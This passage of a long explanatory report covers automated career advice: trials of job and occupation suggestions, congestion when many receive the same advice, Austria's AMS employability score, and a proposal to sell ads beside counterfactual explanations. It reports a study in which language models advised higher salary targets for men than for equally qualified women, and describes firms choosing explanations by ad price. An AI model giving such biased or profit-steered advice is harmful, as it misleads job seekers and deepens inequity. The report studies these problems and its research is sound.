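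The advice can also depend on the job seeker's apparent gender. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job, varying the candidate's gender but not the qualifications. In the larger of two experiments, only first names and pronouns signalled gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help a higher priority for men, although the requests didn't mention children or personal preferences.

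These questions were about job offers rather than rejections, and all the names were stereotypically white. Other studies point to differences by origin and class. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) included a task in which models assigned two job seekers to career fair stalls, such as one hiring dermatologists and one hiring roofers. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that the reputation score of one model's university recommendations was 41% lower for users it classified as poor.

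If skill suggestions follow the same pattern, two people with identical résumés could receive different plans because a model inferred different aims for them. That would interfere with autonomy more directly than a poor choice among Python, SQL and Dutch, since the chatbot would be choosing the user's goal as well as the skills to reach it. A user sees only her own answer, so she has no reason to suspect this. She could repeat her question under a man's name, but one comparison would seldom show whether the name made a difference. Born and colleagues found the differences by averaging thousands of answers, and for some models the gap was small compared with the ordinary variation between answers.

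## Skill and job suggestions tried on real job seekers

Born and colleagues measured what chatbots recommend, but nobody in their experiments was looking for a job. Other researchers have studied what real job seekers do with suggestions, mostly from simpler tools than chatbots. Their studies range from 16 people who used a program that identifies their skills to about 500,000 who were sent emails. In several randomised trials, automated advice led people to consider a slightly wider range of jobs, and some groups found more work. In Denmark, however, the benefit disappeared where most job seekers received advice. Most of the trials tested suggestions of occupations or vacancies, so they are weak evidence on whether learning a suggested skill helps.

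### Naming the skills people already have

SkillsIdentifier is a web tool that helps people describe their skills. A job seeker enters up to four past jobs and the job she wants. The tool then uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations, to list six skills from each past job that the new job also requires. These are skills she can already claim, unlike the missing skills that a counterfactual explanation would list.

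Cherubini, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Elucidating Skills for Job Seekers*, tested a French version of the tool in western Switzerland in the summer of 2020. They recruited 16 people who had been looking for work for at least six months and gave them access for three weeks. Eleven were women and ten were immigrants. Thirteen participants used the tool on their own, ten of them only once, and six changed their CV or cover letter as a result.

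One woman had worked as a babysitter, security guard and cleaner and wanted to become a nursing assistant. She hadn't realised that nursing required "active listening", and she added it to her CV. An Iranian immigrant with a technical background learnt how to write "service orientation" in French. The tool also helped a saleswoman who wanted to leave the shop floor, although it had no job title that suited her. She realised she hadn't decided what she wanted, arranged to see her counsellor and took an apprenticeship in a shoe company's warehouse.

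Seven participants found the most basic skills too general to be useful. An administrative assistant said that everyone should be able to write and that she would rather put "text editing". One man never used the tool after the first session because his CV listed his duties job by job and he didn't know where a list of skills would go. Another wanted to see the skills he lacked, how to get them, and what his chances of an interview would be without them. Cherubini and colleagues propose that a later version show missing skills and ways to acquire them.

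They also worry about the idea behind the tool, because breaking people down into skills removes the context that gives their experience meaning, and employers decide which skills count. For immigrants, a cultural difference can look like a lack of skill. Cherubini and colleagues did not interview counsellors, who might have had other concerns.

The study had no comparison group and was too short to show whether anyone found work because of the tool. SkillsIdentifier also uses only job titles, so it gives every former babysitter who wants to be a nursing assistant the same list of skills, whether or not she listens well. If she copies the list without checking it, she may claim a skill she doesn't have.

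### Suggestions of occupations, vacancies and firms

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives advice, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the advice. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller ran an early trial in Edinburgh, in which they used labour market statistics to suggest alternative occupations to unemployed people. They describe it in *Providing low-cost labor market information to assist jobseekers*, published by Microeconomic Insights.

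Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, ran a similar experiment on all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. The advice appeared on the employment service's website, which recipients had to visit every week. One group saw up to three alternative occupations, chosen from the five that earlier job seekers had most often moved into from the same starting point. A second group saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had already picked. A third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

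In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) measured twelve skills and traits, including memory, time management and tolerance of stress, in 1,264 job seekers in Zurich. A job search website ranked occupations for one group by how well they fitted these results, and for another by how similar they were to the person's previous job. This trial came closer than the others to basing advice on skills, but it used the skills to choose occupations and did not tell anyone what to learn.

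Two larger trials recommended particular employers. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (*How can AI improve search and matching?*, 2023) used people's clicks on the country's largest job board to choose which vacancies to show them. In France, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, 2024) studied about 800,000 job seekers and emailed some 500,000 of them links to firms that were likely to hire, whether or not the firms had advertised a post.

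None of these suggestions was a counterfactual explanation, and all of them were much quicker to follow than a skill suggestion. A person can apply for a job in a new occupation tomorrow but may need six months to learn a programming language. The trials can still show whether people follow automated advice, whether it narrows their search, and what happens when many people receive it at once.

### Whether advice narrows the search

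Participants in the internship experiment mostly followed the one route they had read about. In the trials, suggestions more often led people to search more broadly, because several of the researchers had designed them to do so. The Edinburgh job seekers looked at a wider range of occupations and received more interview invitations, mainly if they had been unemployed for longer.

In Zurich, both kinds of recommendation led people to click on vacancies in slightly more occupations, but not on more vacancies overall. For about a quarter of participants, the ten recommended occupations included none that they had told the employment service they were aiming for. The effect on actual job search was probably small, since about half the participants never clicked on a vacancy on the website.

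In the Danish trial, whether job seekers shifted towards alternative occupations or towards the ones they had already chosen depended on the content of the advice. People who saw alternative occupations sent 27.1% of their applications to occupations of the kind the algorithm recommended, compared with 26.5% in the control group. People who saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations sent a slightly larger share of applications to those occupations and spread them less widely. Both changes were tiny, but both advised groups applied to occupations with more vacancies per job seeker than the control group did.

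Searching more widely doesn't always help. Le Barbanchon and colleagues found signs that recommendations outside a person's usual occupations worked better, but in France an application in the job seeker's own occupation was 1.5 times as likely to succeed as one in a neighbouring occupation. Altmann and colleagues cite research by van der Klaauw and Vethaak in which requiring people to search more broadly may have made them less likely to find a job. Such a requirement makes people spend time applying for jobs in occupations that don't suit them, which they could skip if the suggestions were optional.

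Advice can also broaden each person's search while narrowing the range of occupations the group considers. Suppose a hundred shop assistants search only for shop work, and a website suggests office administration to all of them. Each now considers two occupations instead of one, but they all consider the same two. If some would otherwise have thought of nursing or driving, the group may try fewer occupations than it would have without the advice.

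### Who found work

Belot, Kircher and Muller later tried automated suggestions on people in the UK who had been unemployed for a long time. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, report that the suggestions helped people find stable jobs and reach an earnings threshold, and that the effects were larger for those who had been unemployed longer. An earlier version by Belot and colleagues specifies that the effects were significant among people who had searched at least once. The effects on employment in the six trials varied widely:

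| Trial | What people saw | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Occupations | Slightly negative, not significant |
| UK, long-term unemployed | Occupations | More people in stable jobs |
| Denmark | Occupations, vacancy numbers or both | Large gains where few people received advice, none where most did |
| Zurich | Occupations | Positive, not significant |
| Sweden | Vacancies | 0.6% higher employment within six months |
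| France | Firms | 1% more people finding short-term contracts |

The Edinburgh result is hard to interpret because, as What Works Growth points out, many participants dropped out, leaving a small sample. More interviews did not clearly lead to more jobs, so counting only interviews may overstate the benefit of advice.

The effect in France was small mainly because few people acted on the emails. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that the emails raised the share who applied to a recommended firm by only one percentage point, and that one in 143 of the additional applications led to a job. That is worthwhile for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, but the same success rate would be very poor for advice that required each person to take a course.

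People with worse prospects often gained more. In Denmark, suggesting alternative occupations mainly helped people who had been searching where vacancies were scarce, while showing vacancy numbers helped people who had been unemployed for longer. The Swedish recommendations worked better for people who were unemployed or had less education. Belot, de Koning and colleagues advised only people whose occupations had few vacancies per job seeker (*Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*). In an earlier version of that study, they found that employment, hours and income all improved among people in occupations with lasting shortages of work.

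In Zurich, recommendations based on measured skills significantly increased job finding among people who had been badly matched to their previous job and had little experience in it. These people had little to lose by changing occupation. They were a small group, since about 80% of participants had at least four years' experience. Someone with fifteen years in a job that suits her would lose more by switching, even if a model finds an occupation that fits her skills slightly better.

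### Ten posts and thirty people

Congestion occurs when advice loses value because many people follow it and compete for the same jobs. In a variant of the analyst example, suppose that ten analyst jobs are unfilled because no applicant knows SQL. Thirty rejected applicants lack only that skill, and each receives the same correct explanation: "Had you listed SQL, you would have been invited." Each would need 80 hours to learn it.

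| People who learn SQL | Chance of a post for each | Hours of study per post filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80 |
| 10 | 100% | 80 |
| 20 | 50% | 160 |
| 30 | 33% | 240 |

If all thirty learn SQL, the employers fill their posts, but twenty people have studied for 80 hours without getting one. The result is worse if ten other people already knew SQL and would have filled the posts anyway. With V posts, m people who already have the skill and n who learn it, the chance of a post for each is

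V / (m + n), as long as there are at least as many people as posts.

Here that is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. On average, 7.5 of the thirty newcomers get a post, displacing 7.5 of the ten people who would otherwise have had one. The newcomers have studied for a total of 2,400 hours without increasing the number of people in work.

An ordinary counterfactual explanation can't show this, because it is calculated for one applicant at a time, with everyone else kept the same. If the employer responds to the extra applicants by raising the pass mark, the advice fails even as a way to get an interview. Jabbari found the same problem in simulations outside hiring.

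### Congestion in Denmark

Altmann and colleagues designed their trial to measure congestion. Nobody received advice in ten Danish municipalities, about 60% of job seekers received it in 44 others, and about 90% received it in another 44. For each job seeker, the researchers then calculated the share of people who received advice across her own municipality and the ones bordering it.

Where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, being shown vacancy numbers or alternative occupations raised a job seeker's working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters received advice, advised people did no better than the control group. In the researchers' linear estimate for alternative occupations, an advised person's earnings advantage over unadvised neighbours shrinks by about 2,600 kroner a year for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share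 of job seekers advised, and reaches zero when that share is about 70%.

Job applications suggest that these results reflect how much competition advised people faced. Where few people received advice, those who did applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group did. Where most people received advice, they competed with one another. The pattern was weaker over twelve months than over the first four weeks, possibly because people noticed the competition and applied elsewhere.

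People who received no advice were not harmed. They may have earned slightly more when more of their neighbours were advised, though the evidence for this gain is weak, probably because advised people stopped competing for some of the jobs they wanted. The SQL example leaves out this effect. Its thirty newcomers would also give up other applications, which would improve other people's chances. Altmann and colleagues note that some traditional job search assistance programmes harmed people who weren't in them, so the Danish result may not hold for every kind of advice.

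The large gains come from areas next to the ten municipalities without advice. In the other municipalities, at least about 60% of job seekers received advice, so an advised person could live in an area with a share below half only if she lived next to one of the ten. Altmann and colleagues checked job seekers from the year before and found no significant link between their employment and the share who would later receive advice in their area. This makes it less likely that the areas differed from the start, but repeating the trial with more low-share areas would make the size of the gain more certain.

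Congestion could be worse for skill suggestions than for the Danish advice. A job seeker who finds too many rivals in one occupation can apply for jobs in another next week, but she can't get back six months spent on a course. On the other hand, a skill may be useful in several occupations, and employers may create more jobs once they can find qualified people. The Antwerp proposal to offer a whole population the skills that appear most often in counterfactuals would need a test like the Danish one before anyone relied on its predicted success rates.

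### Spreading people out

To try to avoid congestion in the French trial, Behaghel and colleagues calculated which recommendations would produce the most hires across all the job seekers. They accounted for how many people each firm was likely to recruit and how much an additional application would reduce the other applicants' chances. Their results suggest that applications succeed less often when a firm receives more of them, but the estimate is imprecise because so few people applied.

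Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* that moving some people out of crowded markets reduced competition for the job seekers who remained, and that increased competition in the markets they moved to only partly offset this gain. Congestion was also limited in the Swedish trial, possibly because its recommendations were based on each person's own clicks and pointed to individual vacancies, so similar people did not all receive the same few suggestions.

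Spreading people across different skills reduces their autonomy. Suppose there are also ten empty posts that require Python and ten that require Dutch. If the service sends ten of the thirty people towards each skill, everyone can get a post. But it has to decide who hears about SQL, the quickest to learn, and who hears about Dutch, which takes a beginner 600 hours. Two people with the same CV would, without knowing it, get different advice so that more people get jobs overall.

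A more open method is to show everyone all three options, with the number of posts and the number of people already learning each skill. Some would choose Dutch because fewer people were competing for those posts, and those who already spoke some Dutch would have the best reason to. The numbers would need frequent updates, or everyone might move to the least crowded option at once. The Danish vacancy numbers were a simple form of this information, and they raised earnings about as much as occupation suggestions did where few people received them.

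### What she wants and what she can get

A job seeker also needs to know which suggestion would be worth the most to her. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that recommendations should combine how much a person would value a job with how likely she is to get it. In their model, the expected gain from applying is

p × G − (1 − p) × R − k

where p is the chance of being hired, G is how much better off she would be in the job than if she kept searching, R is the psychological cost of a rejection and k is the cost of applying. Suppose that R and k are both 1 and that the rejected analyst is considering three vacancies:

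| Vacancy | Gain if hired (G) | Chance (p) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst at a famous firm | 100 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Junior analyst nearby | 40 | 20% | 6.2 |
| Warehouse clerk | 5 | 50% | 1.0 |

The junior post is the best choice, but ranking the jobs by preference puts the famous firm first, and ranking them by the chance of being hired puts the warehouse first. Counting her past applications doesn't identify the best choice either, because an application shows only that she expected some gain, not how much.

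Bied and colleagues tested job recommendations in two trials with the French employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. In the second, new algorithms that also used information about past applications led to many more clicks and applications. One algorithm, designed to approximate the ideal ranking, came close to it by the researchers' own measure, and another that mainly predicted applications did almost as well. The trials compared ways of ranking vacancies and were not designed to measure how many more people would find work if the service adopted one of them.

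The same reasoning applies to skills, except that k may be hundreds of hours of study. A suggestion is worth following only if it leads to a job that the person wants and has a good chance of getting, and the Flemish measure of job reach accounts for neither condition.

### Trials that suggested training

Two trials did encourage people to learn something, though neither computed which skill each person lacked. For *What Prevents Job Seekers from Training?*, Lehner and Schwarz (2026) divided 11,000 unemployed people in Lower Austria into four groups in early 2021 and emailed three of them. The first email described the training on offer, the second added a voucher worth up to €15,000, and the third also named the occupations with the most vacancies. The courses were already free, so the voucher gave nobody any new rights.

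Both the description alone and the description with the voucher raised enrolment by 18% to 21%, or about two percentage points. People who received the voucher were also 27% more likely than the control group to finish a course. The effects were concentrated among women, people with low incomes and people whose caseworkers tended to give little guidance.

Naming the occupations with many vacancies cancelled the gain. Many job seekers, especially those with better prospects, found these occupations unattractive and lost interest in training. In Bied and colleagues' terms, the email contained information about their chances of being hired, but the jobs it named had a low value of G. An employment service that bases skill suggestions only on shortages could put people off courses they would otherwise have taken.

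Over three years, the people who received emails were no more likely to be in work than the control group. Lehner and Schwarz think this was partly because the job market recovered quickly after the pandemic while trainees were still in class. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on jobs, because employment would have risen by only about two percentage points even if every additional trainee had found work because of the course.

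Among people who completed a course, those who had received an email were 6 percentage points more likely to be in work. Lehner and Schwarz take this as a sign that the emails led people to courses that suited them better. They may be right, but the lottery determined only who received an email, not who finished a course, so the two groups of graduates may have differed in other ways.

The other trial had a similar result with a different kind of advice. In *Closing the Mismatch*, an experiment with 100,000 participants, Leduc and Tojerow (2025) told recently unemployed people about shortage occupations and the training for them. Enrolment in general courses, which teach skills useful in many jobs, rose by 6%, but enrolment in training for the shortage occupations did not rise. People searched more for jobs in high demand, but employment stayed the same. Information alone may be enough to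 change where people look for work, but not to persuade them to spend months preparing for a new occupation.

In Austria a job seeker also needs her caseworker's approval to enrol. In a survey that Lehner and Schwarz cite, 87% of caseworkers said they assigned people to the training of their choice, but one job seeker told the researchers, "No one cares if a course fits your profile or not." An email describing the courses directly to job seekers at least lets them ask for a particular one instead of waiting for the caseworker to propose one.

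## The Austrian employability score: when most of what counts cannot be changed

Caseworkers at the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service, approve courses for unemployed people. AMS planned to give caseworkers, from January 2021, a computed score of each client's chances of finding work, which would influence how much support the client received. Most of the score came from facts that a job seeker cannot change, such as her age, sex, health and employment history. AMS never introduced the system nationwide, but it published one of the equations, so we can calculate what a job seeker could have learned from a counterfactual explanation.

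### Two predictions and three groups

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe the method. Their firm, Synthesis Forschung, used records of past job seekers to estimate two chances for each new one. The short-term chance is that of working at least 90 days without a subsidy in the next seven months, and the long-term chance that of working at least 180 such days in the next two years. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, set out the support that AMS planned for each group:

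| Group | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Fewer programmes, because these people should find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | Most of the money for programmes |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Fewer programmes, and supervision by an outside organisation |

AMS justified this plan by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the high and low groups. But *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones, so moving money between the two groups would not have brought the expected gains.

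Someone who wanted a course was therefore best off in the medium group. A job seeker would have received more help by moving from low to medium, but less by moving from medium to high. This complicates any search for recourse, which depends on knowing which outcome is favourable.

### A woman over 50 with a health impairment

The published equation calculates the short-term chance by adding up points and converting the total into a probability with the function σ from the programming example. The starting value of 0.10, which σ converts to 52%, applies to an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling who has worked in services and lives in the most favourable type of region. He has no health impairment or care obligations, has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and did not register as unemployed in that time.

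A woman over 50 with a health impairment who otherwise matches this description has a total of

0.10 − 0.14 (woman) − 0.70 (aged 50 or over) − 0.67 (health impairment) = −1.41

which gives her a 20% chance. To enter the high group she needs a total of about 0.66, or 2.07 more points.

| Change to her record | Total | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.41 | 20% |
| School-leaving exam or degree | −1.40 | 20% |
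| Previous job in production | −1.24 | 22% |
| Apprenticeship | −1.13 | 24% |
| Apprenticeship and previous job in production | −0.96 | 28% |
| Male, under 30 and healthy | 0.10 | 52% |
| Apprenticeship, and registered as unemployed in three of the past four years | 0.85 | 70% |

She cannot change her age or her employment record, and her sex and citizenship are practically fixed too. A health impairment may improve, but rarely through her own choice. The equation takes her occupation from her previous job, so she would have to find work in production before it could raise her score. Moving could help someone in a worse region, but she already lives in the best type. That leaves education, where an apprenticeship would raise her chance by about five percentage points (from 19.6% to 24.4%) and a university degree would barely affect it.

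The last row shows that one of the shortest ways into the high group is to have been unemployed before, which would be absurd as advice. Past spells of unemployment raise the score by up to 1.98 points for people who registered in at least three of the four years. Many of them may be seasonal workers who soon return to their jobs. No Austrian without such a spell can reach the high group in this equation, since even a healthy young man with an apprenticeship and a production job gets only 63%.

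According to Allhutter and colleagues, participation in AMS programmes is one of the few inputs that job seekers have some influence over. Past participation lowers the score, by 0.21 points for training and 0.57 for support measures, probably because AMS sent people with poorer prospects to these programmes. A counterfactual search that used the equation to produce advice would still recommend avoiding courses.

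The 25% limit for the low group applies to the long-term chance, so her 20% does not put her in that group. AMS did not publish the weights for the long-term prediction. In a letter to the digital rights group epicenter.works, AMS (2019) estimated that documenting the remaining models would cost about €4,500. Without the weights, nobody outside AMS could work out whether she would be in the low group, or whether an apprenticeship would lift her out of it. Being in the low group might have had milder consequences than it seems. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) reports that people over 50 and people with disabilities would have received additional support whatever their score.

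### What an honest explanation would tell her

An honest explanation would first state that age and health lower her predicted chance the most, and that nothing she can do now would bring her into the high group. It could add that people with an apprenticeship found work somewhat more often. It should also make clear that this difference comes largely from people who trained when they were young, so completing an apprenticeship after 50 may have a different effect.

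She would also need to know what each group receives, because a higher score can reduce her support. If the young man from the starting example also had one short spell of unemployment, his chance would be 68%, which would put him in the high group. A woman with the same record would have a 65% chance and be in the medium group, provided her long-term chance was at least 25%. The deduction for being a woman would then give her better access to courses than he has. At the lower limit, a similar deduction could put a woman below the medium group.

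### From the ban in 2020 to the ruling in 2025

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority forbade AMS to use the system from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the authority thought the law governing AMS described its tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling. The authority also regarded the score as an automated decision, because only internal guidelines reserved the final decision for counsellors and some counsellors might simply adopt the computed result.

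The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that counsellors had to discuss the score with the job seeker and decide for themselves. Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. Under its test, a score is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what someone else does and thereby significantly affects the person scored. The court repeated the test in June 2026 in a case about a credit score (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

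The Federal Administrative Court then reconsidered the case and lifted the ban again on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found counsellors kept full authority and could override the score. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

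AMS won in court in 2025, but it had already deleted the system's data and everything it had developed for the system in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, and so lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) records that AMS was still planning a nationwide introduction in May 2022. After the ruling, however, AMS head Johannes Kopf said that it would not revive the system and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

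### Explaining the score to thirty people

Schmude and colleagues used the Austrian system to study how people without technical training understand an explanation of an algorithm. They recruited 30 participants, mostly in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office. Five worked in employment services and five were looking for work.

Everyone saw a flowchart that followed an invented job seeker, Hannah, from registration to the counsellor's decision. Ten people read the details as text, ten heard them from a researcher whom they could question throughout, and ten clicked through an interactive version. They then judged the fairness of decisions about three other job seekers. Finally, they explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat a woman with care obligations and why a similar man without any scored higher. To do this, they had to find the differences that mattered,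 much as a counterfactual explanation does.

The researchers looked for six signs of understanding in the answers, such as explaining the system, empathising with those affected and reflecting on one's own views. Nobody showed all six, though several people combined up to four in one answer. People who had read the text had the most difficulty. A car mechanic in that group said he would have preferred someone to explain it, so he could ask questions until he understood. People who had talked to a researcher spoke more, and more often empathised or reflected on themselves.

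Part of that difference may come from who was in each group. Job seekers tended to respond with empathy, and at least three people in the conversation group were looking for work, compared with none in the text group. The study also lacked a group that got no explanation, so it cannot show how much any of the three versions added to what people already understood.

All participants could say whether they found the decisions fair, although those who understood less gave less detailed reasons. One job seeker asked whether women automatically got fewer points, and then said, "Where does discrimination begin, where does it end?" She could ask this because she had heard how the whole system worked. If she had received only a suggestion to complete an apprenticeship, she would have learnt nothing about the points for gender. The study did not test whether participants could tell which parts of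 a score they could change.

### A shortage of jobs in a personal score

If the woman in the worked example lived in the least favourable type of region, the equation would deduct another 0.83 points. Her chance would fall from 20% to 10%, although her skills, health and willingness to work would be the same. The region's score depends on how many people there become unemployed and how many find jobs, but the result would appear in her file as her own prospects.

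Allhutter and colleagues argue that the system turns conditions in the labour market into a personal deficit. Nearly all its inputs describe the job seeker, but the weights on those inputs reflect the economy and employers' hiring practices. Care obligations, for instance, lower a woman's score by 0.15 points but do not change a man's, because AMS had observed that they hardly affected men's prospects. AMS was legally allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but used none in the model. Allhutter and colleagues also see a contradiction in a policy that makes people responsible for their own employability and then measures it mostly by things they cannot influence.

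AMS replied in its 2019 letter that leaving out such facts would distort the result. It gave the example of a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness and can no longer practise his profession. If the model ignored his age and illness, AMS argued, it would rate his chances as excellent, and he would hardly feel taken seriously. AMS added that it runs many programmes to counter disadvantages in the labour market. On this view, help has to start from a diagnosis of the person's situation, including the discrimination they are likely to face.

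This is a good reason to take age and health into account, but it does not justify giving fewer courses to the people with the worst prospects. Allhutter and colleagues point out that Australia, Ireland and Sweden use similar predictions to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and give them extra support early. The WIFO evaluation likewise recommends giving priority to the most disadvantaged.

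The score is also a weak diagnosis. It reduces every health problem to yes or no and leaves out motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Everyone with the same combination of inputs gets the same number. Holl and colleagues report that, among people with complete records, 85% of the predictions for the low group at the start of unemployment were correct. That group made up 4% of about 440,000 cases, so the model was wrong about roughly 2,600 people, who did find 180 days of work within two years.

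A counsellor would have to find out which obstacle matters most and who could remove it. For instance, an employer might be able to adapt the work to the woman's impairment, and then she would not need a course. The published equation has no input for such a change, so no counterfactual search could find it.

### Suggestions from the office that pays the benefit

Ignoring advice to retrain is riskier for a job seeker when it comes from an employment service than when it comes from a friend. According to Allhutter and colleagues, Austrians who want to receive benefits have to sign an agreement that obliges them, among other things, to take part in AMS programmes. If her counsellor proposes a course under that agreement, she has to consider how refusing might affect her income as well as whether the course suits her.

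AMS planned some safeguards. Counsellors were to treat the score as a second opinion, discuss it with the job seeker and record in the agreement if she saw her chances differently. But according to training slides (AMS, 2020), the counsellor's judgement was final except when a fixed rule determined the job seeker's group, as for a client who had already been promised a job, or when a further check, the "Perspektivencheck", reached a different result.

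Experience in Poland suggests that counsellors may seldom use their freedom to disagree. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) cites research in which Polish employment staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles a computer assigned, sometimes even when they knew a profile was wrong. The system recorded their overrides. Allhutter and colleagues cite a finding that Polish counsellors became more suspicious of job seekers who asked how the system had calculated their profile, so a person who depends on her counsellor's goodwill may decide not to ask.

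Poland's system worked differently, so the 99.4% figure doesn't predict what would have happened in Austria. But the Austrian plan would have made it difficult for counsellors to disagree with the score. They would have seen a single number with very little explanation, while a comparable Dutch tool gives its users more information. The Austrian counsellors were also supposed to work faster, and overruling the score would have taken time, because they would have had to find out what it left out and then justify their decision.

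The help planned for the low group shows how a suggestion can fail to address a person's actual problem. Allhutter and colleagues quote a ministry document that proposed to stabilise these people's personal situation and strengthen their motivation, but the model had no data on motivation. If the woman in the example had been placed in this group mainly because of her age and health, AMS might have sent her to a programme meant to increase her motivation to work.

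Delobelle and colleagues recommend using such software only to advise, and training counsellors to treat its results as open to challenge. It could show someone with an unusual career how many people like her the service has seen, what they tried and how they fared. The suggestions would remain advice only if she could look at them without the employment service writing them into her agreement, and turn them down without risking her benefit.

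## A proposal to sell advertisements beside explanations

An employment service that pays a job seeker's benefit can make a suggestion costly to refuse. A company that earns money from suggestions can influence her by showing her the ones that pay best. In 2023, Greene and colleagues proposed an online platform where advertisers would bid to appear beside counterfactual explanations. In their main example, a rejected applicant whose CV lacked Python sees an advertisement for a 60-day Python course next to the explanation. They argue that this income could persuade companies to offer explanations, and they also simulate how it could distort the explanations.

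### From rejection to advertisement

The platform would connect rejected applicants, the employers or recruitment agencies that explain their decisions, and advertisers such as sellers of online courses. It would share the advertising income with the employers. The platform is modelled on Google's AdSense, which gives 68% of the income to the websites that carry the advertisements.

The process would work like this:

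1. An applicant applies online, and the employer's model rejects her.
2. The employer's software generates one or more explanations and picks one by the employer's own criteria, such as the fewest changes.
3. The employer sends the explanation to the platform with keywords such as "Python" and, in some versions, personal data about the applicant.
4. Advertisers have already set a price for each keyword, and their software bids automatically. The employer can set a minimum price.
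5. The highest bidder wins, and the applicant sees the decision, the explanation and the advertisement together.

The auction and display would take no more than a tenth of a second. Greene and colleagues also mention a variant in which the employer submits several explanations and the applicant sees the one advertisers value most, but they expect most employers to refuse to give advertisers that much control.

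Advertisers would pay well, the argument goes, to reach an applicant who has just learnt that she lacks Python, because she resembles someone who searches for "How to learn Python?" But Greene and colleagues themselves point out that the person searching already wants to learn Python, whereas the applicant gets that goal from the explanation. Whoever picks the explanation therefore also creates the demand for the advertised course.

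Bidders would also find out that a particular person had been rejected, and why. A more private version would give them only the type of job, such as data science, but they would probably pay less for that.

### Five cents per rejection

To estimate the income from hiring, Greene and colleagues take Google as an employer. They assume that it receives 3 million applications a year, accepts 0.67% of them, and shows every rejected applicant an explanation with an advertisement. For clicks and prices they borrow the averages for search advertisements in the employment sector, which are a click rate of 2.42% and $2.04 per click:

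2,980,000 × 2.42% × $2.04 ≈ $147,000 a year

That is about five cents for each rejected applicant, so a firm that rejects 1,000 people a year would earn $49 before the platform takes its share. The estimate could be too low if applicants click more often than search engine users, or too high if few ask for an explanation. Either way, the average advertisement would bring in very little, so an employer that wanted more would have to find explanations that attract higher bids.

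### Choosing explanations by price

Greene and colleagues imagine an applicant, Sally, who could have got an interview by learning Python, getting an MBA from a top business school, or gaining three more years of experience, among other changes. Python is probably the easiest for her. But if business schools have bid the most in the past, the employer has a reason to tell her about the MBA. An employer that doesn't yet know the prices might show her a worse explanation just to find out what it earns.

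They tested the effect of such choices on German credit data, with DiCE generating the explanations for 330 loan applicants. Four features, including housing and length of employment, were worth ten times as much per click as the others. The researchers then scaled up the income to the 75.5 million credit card applications that they estimate Americans make each year. The published totals imply these numbers of applicants:

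| What the lender does | Rejected, out of 330 | Rejected people told a high-priced feature | Advertising income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses DiCE's standard settings | 41 | 15 | $4.5 million |
| Looks for high-priced features first | 41 | 39 | $9.4 million |
| Adds an unneeded high-priced feature | 41 | 41 | $11.2 million |
| Raises the pass mark | 218 | 55 | $14.7 million |
| Raises the pass mark and adds an unneeded feature | 218 | 218 | $45.1 million |

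The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed tenfold price difference, and nobody knows what the difference would be for skills. A more telling result is that the share of rejected applicants whose explanations mentioned a high-priced feature rose from 37% to 95% when the lender searched for those features first, although the model and its decisions stayed the same.

An applicant would find this hard to detect, because each of those explanations is true. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023), by two of the same researchers and a colleague, lists ways a company can get the explanation it prefers without changing the model. It can switch to another explanation algorithm, change the settings, or rerun one with a random component until a convenient answer appears. Some philosophers call this "explanation hacking".

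### If Python courses pay most

Suppose that in the analyst example advertisers pay $4 per click for Python, $2 for SQL and $1 for Dutch. As in the credit simulation, only the most expensive skill in an explanation earns money. With a click rate of 2.42%, the employer can expect the following income from each rejected applicant, before the platform's share:

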